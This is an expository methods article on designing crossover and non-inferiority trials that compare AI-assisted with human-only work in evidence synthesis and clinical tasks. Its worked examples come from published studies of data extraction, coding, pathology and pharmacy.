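The rules for using AI in evidence synthesis, which is the work of finding, screening and combining all the studies on a question, already resemble a non-inferiority requirement. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and three partner organisations. They allow review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. The organisations give no margin, but ask review authors to consider who will use the review and how many errors are tolerable for its purpose.

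Cochrane's CESAR project is comparing AI tools with the usual review process, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently. The protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), sets the comparison within roughly 15 real review updates and lets the researchers drop weak tools and add new ones as results come in. These decisions require thresholds. People in the field do not agree on what counts as good enough, so the team drew on a survey of their expectations (Gartlehner, *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*).

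Gartlehner gives the main thresholds in a presentation in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. Sensitivity here is the share of relevant studies, or of data items, that a process correctly picks up. Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that it leaves out.

| Outcome | Drop the tool if the estimate is | Drop the tool if the upper 95% limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
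| Full-text screening: specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Data extraction: sensitivity | below 90% | below 98% |
| Data extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2.5% |

Gartlehner calls the limits in the last column "non-inferiority margins", but the sensitivity limit is not used as it would be in a non-inferiority test. In such a test, researchers accept a tool only if the lower end of its confidence interval meets the margin, whereas in CESAR they drop a tool only if the upper end is below the limit. For example, a tool that finds 17 of 20 relevant studies has an estimated sensitivity of 85%, with an exact interval from 62% to 97%, so it is kept. With less data, the interval is wider and the tool is more likely to be kept. This is a sensible way to avoid discarding a promising tool too early, but it does not show that the tool is non-inferior, and Gartlehner describes the planned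 analysis as exploratory and descriptive.

The thresholds are also fixed numbers, although every tool in CESAR has a human comparison beside it, so the project could drop a tool whose users do better than people working without it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI extraction checked by a person with a human-only process in six real reviews. Sensitivity was 89.4% with AI and 86.5% without, so both would fall below CESAR's 90% threshold if CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without, with upper limits of 2.8% and 3.1%. Both would also fail CESAR's threshold for errors if the team applies the upper limit, as the presentation says. That may be a slip, because the optimistic end of an interval for errors is the lower one.

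### Concordance is not equivalence

Other researchers measure concordance, which is how often the two methods give the same answer. Concordance is the primary outcome in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for a study of 100 trials of children's medicine in Canada. One pair of researchers will extract and check the data by hand. In a second pair, one person will prompt Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the data and the other will check the result. The protocol includes no margin and no test of non-inferiority or equivalence.

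Two methods can have high concordance without being equally good. If they agree on 970 of 1,000 figures and the human-only method is right on the other 30, concordance is 97%, but the AI-assisted method is 3 percentage points less accurate.

Low concordance between two processes does not show that one is more accurate. In Gartlehner and colleagues' six reviews, the AI-assisted and human-only processes agreed on only 77.2% of 9,341 items, but their accuracy was 91.0% and 89.0% respectively. Mistakes cannot explain all the disagreement. With error rates of 9.0% and 11.0%, at most 20% of items contained a mistake by either process, but the processes disagreed on 22.8%. In at least 2.8% of items, the two answers must therefore have differed although both counted as correct.

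In the Canadian study, a senior researcher will judge only the items on which the pairs disagree. If both pairs misread the same sentence in the same way, nobody will notice, so the study cannot measure how accurate either method is overall. It can still measure the difference between them, because an item on which they agree is either right for both or wrong for both:

difference in accuracy = (items only the AI-assisted pair got right − items only the human-only pair got right) ÷ all items

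Accuracy has to be calculated over all 4,400 independent items the study will have. The protocol proposes counting only the items on which the AI-assisted and human-only pairs disagree. Suppose they disagree on 440 items, and the AI-assisted pair is right on 200 of these, the human-only pair on 220 and neither on 20. Accuracy on the disputed items is then 45% for the AI-assisted pair and 50% for the human-only pair, which looks alarming, but the difference over all 4,400 items is less than half a percentage point. The researchers could use that figure for a non-inferiority test if they fixed the margin in advance.

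But with only one pair per method, the result would apply only to those pairs, and a careless checker could be mistaken for a poor tool. In a crossover, the pairs would swap methods halfway through.

### Setting the margin

The most direct way to set a margin is to work out how much time it takes to correct an error. Suppose each batch contains 200 figures, and an analyst working by hand gets 6 of them wrong, or 3%. A colleague spends about 5 minutes finding and fixing each wrong figure. If the tool saves 20 minutes a batch, four extra errors (2 percentage points) would cancel the saving, and the tool would no longer be worth having. An employer who wants to keep at least half the saving would accept no more than two extra errors a batch, which gives the margin of 1 percentage point used above.

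This calculation accepts lower accuracy in return for saved time, so it holds only if the tool saves that time. If the tool saves 10 minutes instead of 20, the same two errors cancel the whole saving. The EMA accepts that a modest loss of effect may be worthwhile when a drug has another important advantage, but it does not let a company widen the margin for an advantage it only expects. The employer should likewise choose a margin that the smallest worthwhile saving would justify, and test for that saving in the same trial.

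Where a mistake could harm a patient, it makes sense to set a separate margin for serious errors rather than measure all errors by the minutes needed to correct them. Otherwise, ten fewer slips of wording could offset one invented result. Both CESAR and the Canadian protocol define a major error as one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. In the six reviews, the rate of major errors was 0.2 percentage points lower with the AI-assisted process than with the human-only one. If all the items were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher, which would meet a non-inferiority margin of 0.5 points but not one of 0.2.

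Differences between people can also help set the margin. If two competent analysts often differ by a point in accuracy on the same batch, and the employer doesn't mind which of them does the work, a loss of much less than a point is hard to call unacceptable. In rapid reviews, a single person often screens the studies, although Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimated 13% risk that they wrongly exclude a relevant one. The margin should be no larger than the differences people tolerate in each other, because differences between analysts partly cancel out over many batches, whereas a loss caused by the tool affects everyone who uses it.

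When a tool replaces a safeguard, researchers can ask how much of the safeguard's benefit should remain. Drug regulators use this reasoning to make sure a new drug is still better than a placebo. Suppose past studies show that a second human screener finds between 5 and 11 more relevant studies per 100 (95% interval). To be cautious, the researchers use the lower figure. If an AI tool replaces the second screener, a margin of 2 studies per 100 would then preserve at least (5 − 2)/5, or 60%, of the benefit. EMA warns that such a percentage does not justify a margin by itself. If the safeguard prevents a great deal of harm, losing 40% of its benefit may be unacceptable.

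If the margin is too wide, a finding of non-inferiority means little. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the tool could raise the analysts' errors from 6 a batch to almost 16 and still count as non-inferior. Correcting the ten extra errors would take 50 minutes, while the tool saves only 20. Five points sounds small when the analysts are right 97% of the time, so it helps to state the margin as a number of errors as well. Researchers are often tempted to widen the margin when they cannot recruit enough people for a strict one. The EMA advises them to admit instead that the trial cannot show what they hoped.

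Margins can also add up. AI tools change often, and an employer might test each new version against the one before it. With a margin of 1 point each time, accuracy could fall by almost 4 points over four updates even though every version passed its test. Comparing each version with the human-only condition prevents this.

No regulator supplies a ready-made margin. EMA ruled out a single margin for all situations in its 2005 guideline, which is due to be replaced by a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration, is about proving that drugs work. Neither agency wrote its guidance for office software, but the central requirement still applies. Researchers must fix the margin beforehand and explain why a loss of that size would be acceptable.

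Researchers often state a non-inferiority margin without justifying it. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found a stated margin in 98% of them and a justification in 45%. A later review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, found a justification in about half. Under the CONSORT extension for these trials, researchers should report both. Piaggio and colleagues published the current version in 2012, as listed in the EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013).

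### How a poor trial favours the tool

Sloppy work in a trial usually makes superiority harder to show, because it blurs any difference between the conditions. The same blurring makes it easier to claim non-inferiority or equivalence, so EMA insists on assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect a difference if there is one.

Trials of AI tools can lose this ability in several ways. If the reports are so easy that analysts make no mistakes in either condition, even a bad tool will appear non-inferior. If some analysts secretly use a chatbot in the human-only condition, the trial partly compares AI with AI. Coarse scoring has a similar effect, and EMA advises against reducing a continuous measure to pass or fail. In the analysts' trial, the number of wrong figures in each form is a better outcome than whether the form is acceptable.

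Carryover can add to the problem in a crossover, because it biases the result by half of whatever effect people keep after losing the tool. Suppose the tool lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points because analysts stop checking their figures, and those who start with it still lose 1 point when they work by hand. The trial would then show a loss of only 1 point. An employer with a non-inferiority margin of 1.2 points could accept a tool whose true loss exceeds it, and recruiting more analysts would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

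## Allocating people and tasks to sequences

After the employer has settled what to claim, the researcher assigns each analyst an order of conditions and a set of reports. The researcher lists the possible sequences, groups the analysts by experience, randomises them to sequences in blocks within each group, hides the next allocation from whoever enrols them, and reveals the condition only when work starts.

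### Why two sequences are not enough

Analysts who did the same batch twice would remember some of the figures, so the employer needs two task sets. One of them will probably be harder. Suppose set 2 takes 12 minutes longer than set 1. As before, the tool saves 20 minutes and practice saves 10 minutes in the second period.

If every analyst does set 1 by hand and set 2 with the tool, those who begin by hand appear to save 18 minutes (20 + 10 − 12), and those who begin with the tool appear to lose 2 (20 − 10 − 12). Even if the order is randomised, the average apparent saving is 8 minutes instead of 20, because the tool is always used on the harder set.

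The researcher could instead have everyone do set 1 first and set 2 second. The apparent savings are then 18 and 22 minutes, and their average is correct. But the researcher sees only that the second period took 2 minutes longer, and can't separate the effect of practice from the difference in difficulty between the sets. If the tool saves more time in one period, the researcher also can't tell whether the set or the timing caused the difference.

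Four sequences solve both problems by combining each order of conditions with each order of sets:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Apparent saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6 analysts) | Human-only, set 1 | AI-assisted, set 2 | 20 + 10 − 12 = 18 |
| 2 (6 analysts) | Human-only, set 2 | AI-assisted, set 1 | 20 + 10 + 12 = 42 |
| 3 (6 analysts) | AI-assisted, set 1 | Human-only, set 2 | 20 − 10 + 12 = 22 |
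| 4 (6 analysts) | AI-assisted, set 2 | Human-only, set 1 | 20 − 10 − 12 = −2 |

In each period, six analysts do set 1 by hand, six do set 2 by hand, six do set 1 with the tool and six do set 2 with the tool. The savings in the four sequences average 20 minutes. The researcher can also calculate the effects of practice and of the harder set. The savings average 30 minutes in sequences 1 and 2 and 10 minutes in sequences 3 and 4, and half of that difference is the 10 minutes from practice. The savings average 32 minutes in sequences 2 and 3 and 8 minutes in sequences 1 and 4, and half of that difference is the 12 minutes from the harder set.

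Matching the sets in advance helps but often fails to make them equally difficult. Johnson and colleagues balanced two sets of five security warnings on the type of weakness, the planned share of false alarms, and the length and complexity of the code. Participants still judged 41% of warnings correctly in one set and 64% in the other. Accuracy differed much less between the two tools, at 46% and 53%. If each tool had always been used with the same set, the comparison of the tools would have included the 23-point gap between the sets.

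The researchers used the four-sequence design, which mostly cancelled the gap between the two task sets. One of the 24 participants used the tools in the wrong order, so each tool was paired with one set 13 times and the other 11 times. This leaves about a twelfth of the gap, or 2 percentage points, in a simple comparison. The researchers found the mistake by checking the order in which the tools were introduced in all 24 sessions.

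Babaeipour and colleagues gave each of 13 clinical research coordinators two trial protocols, drawn at random from 23, and randomised which one came with AI help. They relied on chance to balance the protocols between conditions, and with so few people, one condition could easily have received the longer ones. But drawing protocols at random also makes the result depend less on the peculiarities of particular protocols than using two fixed sets would.

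### Stratifying and blocking

Stratifying means randomising separately within groups, such as new and experienced analysts. It matters less in a crossover than in a parallel-group trial, because each person is compared with themselves and differences in usual speed cancel out. But people may also differ in how much they gain from practice. Suppose the tool saves 20 minutes, and practice in the first period saves new analysts another 20 minutes in the second but saves experienced ones nothing. If nine of the twelve people who begin by hand are new, but only three of the twelve who begin with the tool are, the apparent saving is 35 minutes in the first group and 15 in the second. The average of the two is 25 minutes, which overstates the tool's effect by 5 minutes.

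To prevent this, the researcher randomises the 12 new analysts and the 12 experienced ones separately, with three from each group in every sequence. To keep these numbers equal, the researcher uses blocks of four. Each block contains each of the four sequences once, in random order, and the researcher uses up one block before starting the next.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, warns that stratification has no effect without blocking or a similar restriction. Tossing a coin separately for new and experienced analysts is the same as tossing it for everybody. With 24 tosses, there is about a 15% chance that the two orders will split 16 to 8 or more unevenly. If 16 analysts work by hand first, the simple average of the analysts' time savings rises from 20 minutes to 23.3. Giving both orders equal weight in the analysis removes this error but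 loses some precision.

Using too many strata can leave the sequences unbalanced. If the researcher divides 24 analysts by experience, office and shift, with two categories of each, the eight strata average three people, too few to fill a block of four.

Blocks also make the next allocation easier to guess. A team leader who knows that the block size is four and has seen three different sequences assigned can work out the fourth. This is a particular risk in AI trials because everyone can see who has the tool. The CONSORT guide cites a study of 179 trials without blinding in which small blocks were associated with tampering. The guide suggests using larger blocks or randomly varying their size. For example, *Protecting mothers and their infants through screening and comprehensive management*, a 2026 protocol for a trial in Zimbabwe, varies the block size between 2 and 10. With four sequences,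 block sizes have to be multiples of four. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for trial protocols, recommends keeping details such as block size in a separate document.

An employer can often prevent people from guessing the next allocation by recruiting everyone before the trial begins. If 24 analysts have all agreed to take part, the researcher can randomise them all at once.

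### Concealing the allocation and revealing the condition

Allocation concealment prevents the people who enrol participants from knowing which sequence comes next. It is always possible, unlike blinding, which hides the condition after assignment and cannot be done when people can see whether they have an AI tool.

Without allocation concealment, a team leader who wants the tool to succeed could hold back the quickest learners until the next sequence to be assigned is one that starts without the tool. Their improvement in the second period would then count in the tool's favour. The CONSORT guide cites several studies in which trials with inadequate or unclear concealment reported larger effects than properly concealed ones. It recommends that one person generate the list and another enrol participants, without access to the list. In the Zimbabwean trial, a tablet displays the assignment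 only after staff have entered the participant's consent.

The researcher should also delay telling participants which condition they will start with. An analyst who hears on Friday that Monday's batch must be done by hand may swap shifts or practise over the weekend. The SPIRIT guide describes a surgical trial in which the anaesthetist reveals the allocation only once the patient is under general anaesthetic, so that it cannot affect earlier care. In the analysts' trial, participants could learn their condition when the form opens with or without the tool's draft. This protects only the first period, since everyone can then work out which condition comes next.

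### A trial that crossed order with task set

Gallifant and colleagues used the four-sequence design in their trial of AI help with immunotherapy side effects. They enrolled 21 clinical research staff, but four withdrew before starting. After an hour of training and some practice, participants were each assigned to one of the four sequences by a computer-generated allocation. The remaining 17 each reviewed 20 patient notes, one set of ten by hand and the other with AI.

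| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Notes with all six current severity grades correct | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Agreement between staff on grades, set A | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between staff on grades, set B | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They had matched the two sets on length, complexity and number of side effects, but staff working by hand agreed far more on set B than on set A. If they had always used AI on set B and worked by hand on set A, agreement would have appeared to rise by 0.60, compared with 0.34 for the opposite pairing. Because they tested both methods on each set, they could compare AI with manual work on the same set, and the gains were 0.63 on set A and 0.31 on set B.

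The time saving is the most secure result. Median time was 43.5% lower with AI assistance, and neither the note set nor the order significantly affected time. However, participants used a spreadsheet in the human-only condition and a purpose-built interface that highlighted evidence in the notes in the AI-assisted condition, so part of the saving may come from the interface.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. AI assistance raised the odds of getting all six grades right by 45% (95% interval 1% to 108%). When the researchers scored each grade separately, including those for past side effects, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.3%. But only 8 of the 14 participants whose accuracy changed did better with AI, which is close to what chance would produce.

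Agreement could also rise because everyone accepts the same suggestions, including wrong ones. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether staff became more consistent or more complacent. They also took the trial's notes from the collection on which the AI had performed well in earlier tests. The AI scored lower on new notes in routine use, so staff may gain less from it there.

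### A trial that tied task set to period

Chomutare and colleagues wanted to know whether their coding tool helped more with long notes than with short ones. Every participant coded ten long notes first, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. Seventeen people enrolled, and the researchers analysed 300 coded notes from the 15 with complete data. The median times per note were:

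| Sequence | Period 1: long notes | Period 2: short notes |
|---|---|---|
| AB (9 coders) | Human-only: 270 seconds | AI-assisted: 119 seconds |
| BA (6 coders) | AI-assisted: 121.5 seconds | Human-only: 101.5 seconds |

The researchers analysed each period separately. They estimated that the tool saved 123 seconds on a long note (95% interval 81 to 164). They found no clear difference on short notes, where coders with the tool took an estimated 11 seconds longer (interval from 34 seconds slower to 8 seconds faster). Accuracy was higher with the tool, at 67% against 62% on long notes and 70% against 60% on short ones, but neither difference was significant.

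They concluded that such tools are most useful for longer notes. But all the long notes came first, in a single sitting of 40 to 60 minutes. By the time coders reached the short notes, they had practised, they may have been tired, and six of them had already used the tool. If the tool's benefit faded as coders gained practice, the results would look the same as if the benefit depended on note length. No analysis of these data can separate the two explanations, because all the long notes were in period 1 and all the short ones were in period 2.

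Analysing the periods separately also removed the within-person comparison, turning each period into a small parallel-group trial with nine coders in one condition and six in the other. Chomutare and colleagues acknowledge the loss of efficiency, but argue that notes of such different difficulty could not be compared across periods. But a crossover analysis does not require the periods to be equally difficult. Coders in both sequences coded the long notes first, so a constant difference in difficulty cancels out, as it did when all the analysts did set 1 first.

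A rough calculation from the medians shows that a difference in speed between the two groups of coders could fully account for the apparent effect of note length. Coders with the tool were 148.5 seconds faster on long notes and 17.5 seconds slower on short ones, an average saving of 65.5 seconds. The same medians would result if the tool saved 65.5 seconds on every note and the six BA coders were simply 83 seconds faster than the others. The BA coders used the tool on long notes, so the two advantages would add up to 148.5 seconds. They coded short notes by hand, so the other group's 65.5-second saving from the tool would fall 17.5 seconds short of the BA coders' 83-second advantage.

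The BA group was probably faster. The notes were in Swedish, and five of the six BA coders were Swedish, compared with three of the nine AB coders. The BA group also had a larger share of coders with more than five years' experience. Stratifying by country would have removed most of this imbalance. The tool may still help more with long notes, but the trial is weak evidence for this. The reported intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat ten notes coded by the same person as independent.

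The trial was not strictly randomised either. The website assigned people to the two sequences in turn, and the CONSORT guide says researchers should not describe this method as random. Coders enrolled themselves online, so it is unlikely that anyone deliberately steered them into a particular sequence. But alternating 17 people gives groups of nine and eight, and if the website alternated strictly, both people missing from the analysis were in the BA group.

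The researchers could have answered their question by putting five long and five short notes in each set, then using the four sequences. Every coder would then have coded both long and short notes in each condition and each period.

### More periods

With four batches per analyst, the researcher can use the sequences ABBA and BAAB, where A is work by hand and B is work with the tool. Suppose practice makes each batch 10 minutes faster than the one before, so the four batches take 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes less than the first. In ABBA, practice saves 0 + 30 minutes on the two batches by hand and 10 + 20 on the two with the tool, so a steady practice effect cancels within each person. In ABAB, practice would save 20 minutes on the batches by hand and 40 on those with the tool, a bias of 10 minutes per batch in the tool's favour.

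The benefit of practice usually levels off, however. If practice saves 0, 10, 15 and 17 minutes per batch in the four periods, ABBA favours the tool by 4 minutes per batch. BAAB favours working by hand by the same amount, so the trial still needs both sequences.

Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, point out that repeating a condition also lets the researcher see how much one person's results vary under that condition, which is not possible in an AB/BA trial. Repeats such as AA and BB can also help with estimating carryover. However, they double the work and require rotating four task sets instead of two.

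### More than one tool

To compare working by hand (A) with three AI tools (B, C and D), the researcher could use a Latin square, in which each condition appears once in every sequence and once in every period. The simplest has the sequences ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. But B comes straight after work by hand in three of these and first in the other, so it never directly follows another tool. If people carry useful habits from one tool to the next, the comparison will be biased against B.

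A Williams design is a Latin square, or a pair of them, that also balances which condition comes before which. *Registration of phase 3 crossover trials on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a review of 124 crossover trials, lists two that registered this square:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |
| 4 | C | A | D | B |

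Tool B follows A in sequence 1, C in sequence 3 and D in sequence 4. Each of the other conditions also follows every other condition exactly once. This spreads carryover evenly if it lasts only one period and depends only on the preceding condition, but it does not remove carryover from the data.

A single Williams square exists for any even number of conditions, but not for three. With ABC, BCA and CAB, B directly follows A twice but A never directly follows B, so the researcher also needs the three reversed sequences. *Ptolemy* (2026) compared three interfaces for exploring data using all six sequences, with two of its 12 participants in each.

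Crossing conditions with tasks requires more people. *MAESTRO* (2026) combined four tasks with four conditions, and full balance required participants in multiples of 16. The first four participants all did task 1 under the same condition, so stopping there would have made it impossible to separate the effect of the task from that of the condition. For such a trial, 16 or 32 analysts would therefore be better than 24. *QuantMind* (2025) used only approximate balance when it compared reading papers without AI, with an ordinary AI assistant and with a new tool.

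Longer trials also give people more chances to drop out, and anyone who misses a period leaves the square incomplete. The simple AB/BA design is still by far the most common, used in 68% of the 124 registered trials.

### Randomising people or cases

In studies of medical images, researchers may randomise cases instead of people. Three radiologists might each read 200 scans twice, starting with AI for a random half of the scans and without it for the rest. Difficult scans are then equally likely to be read in either order, and any memory of a scan from the first reading affects both conditions alike. Each session should mix the two conditions to even out the effects of practice and fatigue.

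But all three radiologists use the AI from the start, so there is no comparison group that began without it. Randomising people to sequences provides one, at least in the first period.

Randomising cases supports a claim about how AI changes the way these radiologists read this kind of scan. The strength of a claim about the whole profession depends on how many people took part, as in the study of eight pathologists. Suppose the time an AI tool saves varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. As an estimate for analysts in general, the average saving for three analysts then has a standard error of at least 15/√3, or 8.7 minutes, however many reports they read. With 24 analysts, the minimum is 3.1 minutes.

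The same limit applies to tasks. If 24 analysts all work on the same 20 reports, the result may depend heavily on those particular reports. The researcher can avoid this by drawing two new sets of ten reports at random for each block of four analysts. Each block is then a complete four-sequence trial, and the six blocks together cover 120 reports.

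## Limiting learning, fatigue and memory between periods

When the analysts start their second batch, they have had practice, they may be tired, and half of them have already used the tool. Randomising the order cancels some of these influences, but the researcher has to limit the rest in advance through the training, the choice of tasks and the gap between periods.

### Six ways people change during a trial

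| What changes | Example among the analysts | Does a random order cancel it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at the task | They find figures faster in the second batch | Yes, if both conditions teach equally | Practice reports before period 1 |
| Fatigue | They slow down in the second batch | Yes, if both conditions are equally tiring | Short sessions on separate days |
| Learning the tool | They struggle with the first few drafts | No, it counts against the tool in either order | Training with the tool |
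| Memory of cases | They recognise a report they have read before | Only if it helps equally in both orders | New reports, or a long gap |
| Habits picked up from the AI | They go straight to the appendix, where the tool kept finding figures | No | Teaching the habit to everyone beforehand |
| Loss of unaided skill | They skim reports after relying on drafts | No | Parallel groups |

Randomising the order cancels out a change between periods only if the change is the same size whichever condition came first. The last two changes in the table, good habits and lost skill, cannot meet that requirement, because only analysts in sequence BA work by hand after using the tool in the trial. Good habits speed up that later work, so the tool's benefit looks too small, while lost skill slows it down, so the benefit looks too large.

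Everyone has to learn the tool, in whichever period they get it. Suppose it saves 20 minutes a batch once people know it, but each analyst loses 6 minutes on the first batch getting used to it. Even a balanced trial will then show a saving of 14 minutes for that batch. That is the right estimate for an employer who wants to know about the first batch, but it is too low for one who plans to train everybody first.

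### Asymmetric transfer

Psychologists call transfer asymmetric when the effect of A on B differs from the effect of B on A. Poulton and Freeman (1966) wrote about unwanted transfer effects of this kind in balanced experiments. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) discusses three ways in which one condition can affect another: practice, carry-over and sensitisation, in which people become more aware of the difference between the conditions. For example, an analyst who has just used the tool may find work by hand tedious and rush it. Greenwald also points out that giving each person only one condition does not remove the influence of context, because a single condition is also a context.

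For the 24 analysts, let g(A) be the minutes they gain in the second period from having worked by hand in the first, and g(B) the minutes they gain from having used the tool. Sequence AB then shows the true saving plus g(A), and sequence BA shows the true saving minus g(B), so

average apparent saving = true saving + (g(A) − g(B))/2

With a true saving of 20 minutes, the result depends on the two gains as follows:

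| Gain after work by hand | Gain after the tool | Apparent saving, AB | Apparent saving, BA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 18 | 30 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 16 | 23 |

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that pooling the two sequences gives the average effect only if the average carryover is the same in both. Some analysts can therefore learn much more than others without biasing the result, as long as the averages match. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, add that researchers often cannot verify this condition in advance.

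Using both task orders controls for practice and boredom if their effect on the second task is similar in either order. The teaching page *The Problem of Carryover Effects* gives the example of people who read a list of colour names and also name colours. They may improve or get bored during the first task, but the effect on the second is probably similar whichever comes first. Similar effects are less likely when a tool does part of the work, because people then practise less of it.

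Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, recorded what ten students did while they added features to an unfamiliar web application, with and without the AI coding assistant Copilot. The students typed or edited code by hand for 95.6% of the time they spent writing code without Copilot, and 52.5% with it. Web searches fell from 13.5% of their working time to 1.9%. Half an hour with Copilot is therefore different practice from half an hour without it, and a student who began with Copilot might enter the second period less prepared to work alone. As the last row of the table shows, if the tool teaches the analysts less about the reports than working by hand does, the trial overstates the saving, even if nobody has lost any skill.

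### Training before the first period

People usually improve fastest at the start, so a few practice reports before period 1 keep much of that improvement out of the trial. The researcher can time these reports and continue the practice until the times stop falling. If an analyst's first five reports with the tool take 14, 11, 9, 8 and 8 minutes, three or four practice reports are probably enough.

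Shihab and colleagues gave their students a 15-minute tutorial before timing them. The students learned about the application and its code, then added a small dialog box as a warm-up. They had Copilot switched on for the first two steps and off for the rest, so they tried both ways of working.

All ten students worked without Copilot first because the researchers did not want it to influence their unaided work. This order prevented carryover from Copilot, but any practice the students gained in the first half could also improve their results with Copilot in the second. With Copilot, they finished the first task in 837 seconds on average, compared with 1,286 without it, and passed 6.3 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. Some of that gain may come from knowing the application's 3,818 lines of code better the second time. The researchers also did not recruit experienced Copilot users, who might have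 gained more, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

Training can also reduce asymmetric transfer. If analysts could learn from the tool's drafts that cost figures are usually in the appendix, the researcher can tell all 24 of them this before the trial. Those who use the tool first will then learn less from it that the others do not already know.

However, if everyone practises with the tool before period 1, nobody in the human-only condition is new to it, and the trial measures how much time the tool saves people who have already learned from it. That may be too strict a test for an employer deciding whether to pay for the tool, since the tips were part of what it provided. The alternative is to train each analyst just before their AI-assisted period. Those who start by hand are then not influenced by the tool, but the asymmetry remains.

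### New tasks, short sessions and separate days

If participants get new reports in the second period, they cannot reuse answers they remember, but matching the two sets takes effort. Shihab and colleagues tested their first pair of tasks, a search bar and a sorting function, on 13 other students and found them too dissimilar. The replacement tasks were adding a distance field and adding a profile picture. Correct solutions needed 80 and 71 lines of code, 29 and 28 program statements, and the same number of variables and control structures. The researchers still rotated the two tasks between the conditions.

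Using new tasks in the second period also allows a short gap between periods. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), six pharmacists looked for prescribing errors in invented patient cases, once alone and once with an AI system's notes. They had an hour and a half to review seven or eight cases in each round, with at least a day between rounds and new cases in the second. Their accuracy was 61% with the AI and 46% without it, but the differences between these two conditions and the AI working alone were not significant.

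A night's rest is enough to recover from ordinary tiredness, and pharmacists could not remember answers to cases they had not seen. But a day later they would still remember what they had learned from the AI's notes. The researchers had prompted the model to go through each prescription as a series of questions, such as whether the patient needed the drug. A pharmacist who found this useful could then work through the same questions without the AI.

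Fatigue can also be asymmetric. If the analysts do both batches in one afternoon, those who begin by hand have worked longer before the second batch than those who begin with the tool, so they are more tired when they switch and the tool looks worse than it is. Putting the periods on separate days, at the same time of day, removes most of this difference. Randomising the order of the reports within each period prevents the same ones from always coming last, when people are most tired.

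### How long a washout needs to be

Researchers who study medical images often show readers the same cases twice, so that neither condition has the harder set. They rely on a washout period to make readers forget the cases. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a four-week washout, as did the lung pathology trial with eight pathologists. *Astra* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a two-week washout before radiologists saw the same CT scans again.

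| Trial | Participants | Cases in the second period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 8 pathologists | The same 658 | 4 weeks |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 pathologists | The same 239 | 4 weeks |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 radiologists for each type of scan | The same 40 of each type | 2 weeks |
| Ong and colleagues | 6 pharmacists | 7 or 8 new ones | At least 1 day |

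Memory can bias the result even if readers never learn the correct answers, because they may remember their own. Suppose pathologists are right on 80% of cases alone and 90% with AI, and in the second period they recognise a tenth of the cases and repeat their earlier answers. Those who began with AI then get 81% right without it. Those who began alone get 89% right with AI, because they repeat some of their earlier mistakes. The gain from AI is 10 points in the first period and 8 in the second, so the trial's overall estimate is 9. In this simple model, the estimate shrinks by exactly the share of cases that readers remember, and randomising the order does not prevent this.

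The lung pathology trial provides some evidence on whether four weeks is enough. Its researchers told the pathologists not to look at the cases or discuss the study during the gap, and they shuffled the cases in each period. Each period took up to two weeks, so a case could return four to eight weeks after it was first read. In the first period, before anyone had seen a case twice, AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.48. Over both periods it multiplied them by 2.31, which implies about 2.15 for the second period if the two count equally.

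The researchers conclude that seeing the cases twice does not explain much of the AI's benefit. That is reasonable, but remembered answers would more likely hide part of the benefit than create it. The drop from 2.48 to 2.15 is about what the simple model predicts if the pathologists repeated a remembered answer in 7% of cases. The drop could also be chance, because the first-period figure compares only four pathologists with four others. Four weeks therefore seems long enough to prevent a large distortion, though not necessarily to erase all memory of the cases.

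Reading time may be more sensitive than accuracy to the order of the periods. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between pathologists who began with AI and those who began without it (P = 0.739), but the order affected reading time overall and confidence when reading biopsies. They take the accuracy result as a sign that memory had little effect on it, and suggest a longer washout for the other outcomes.

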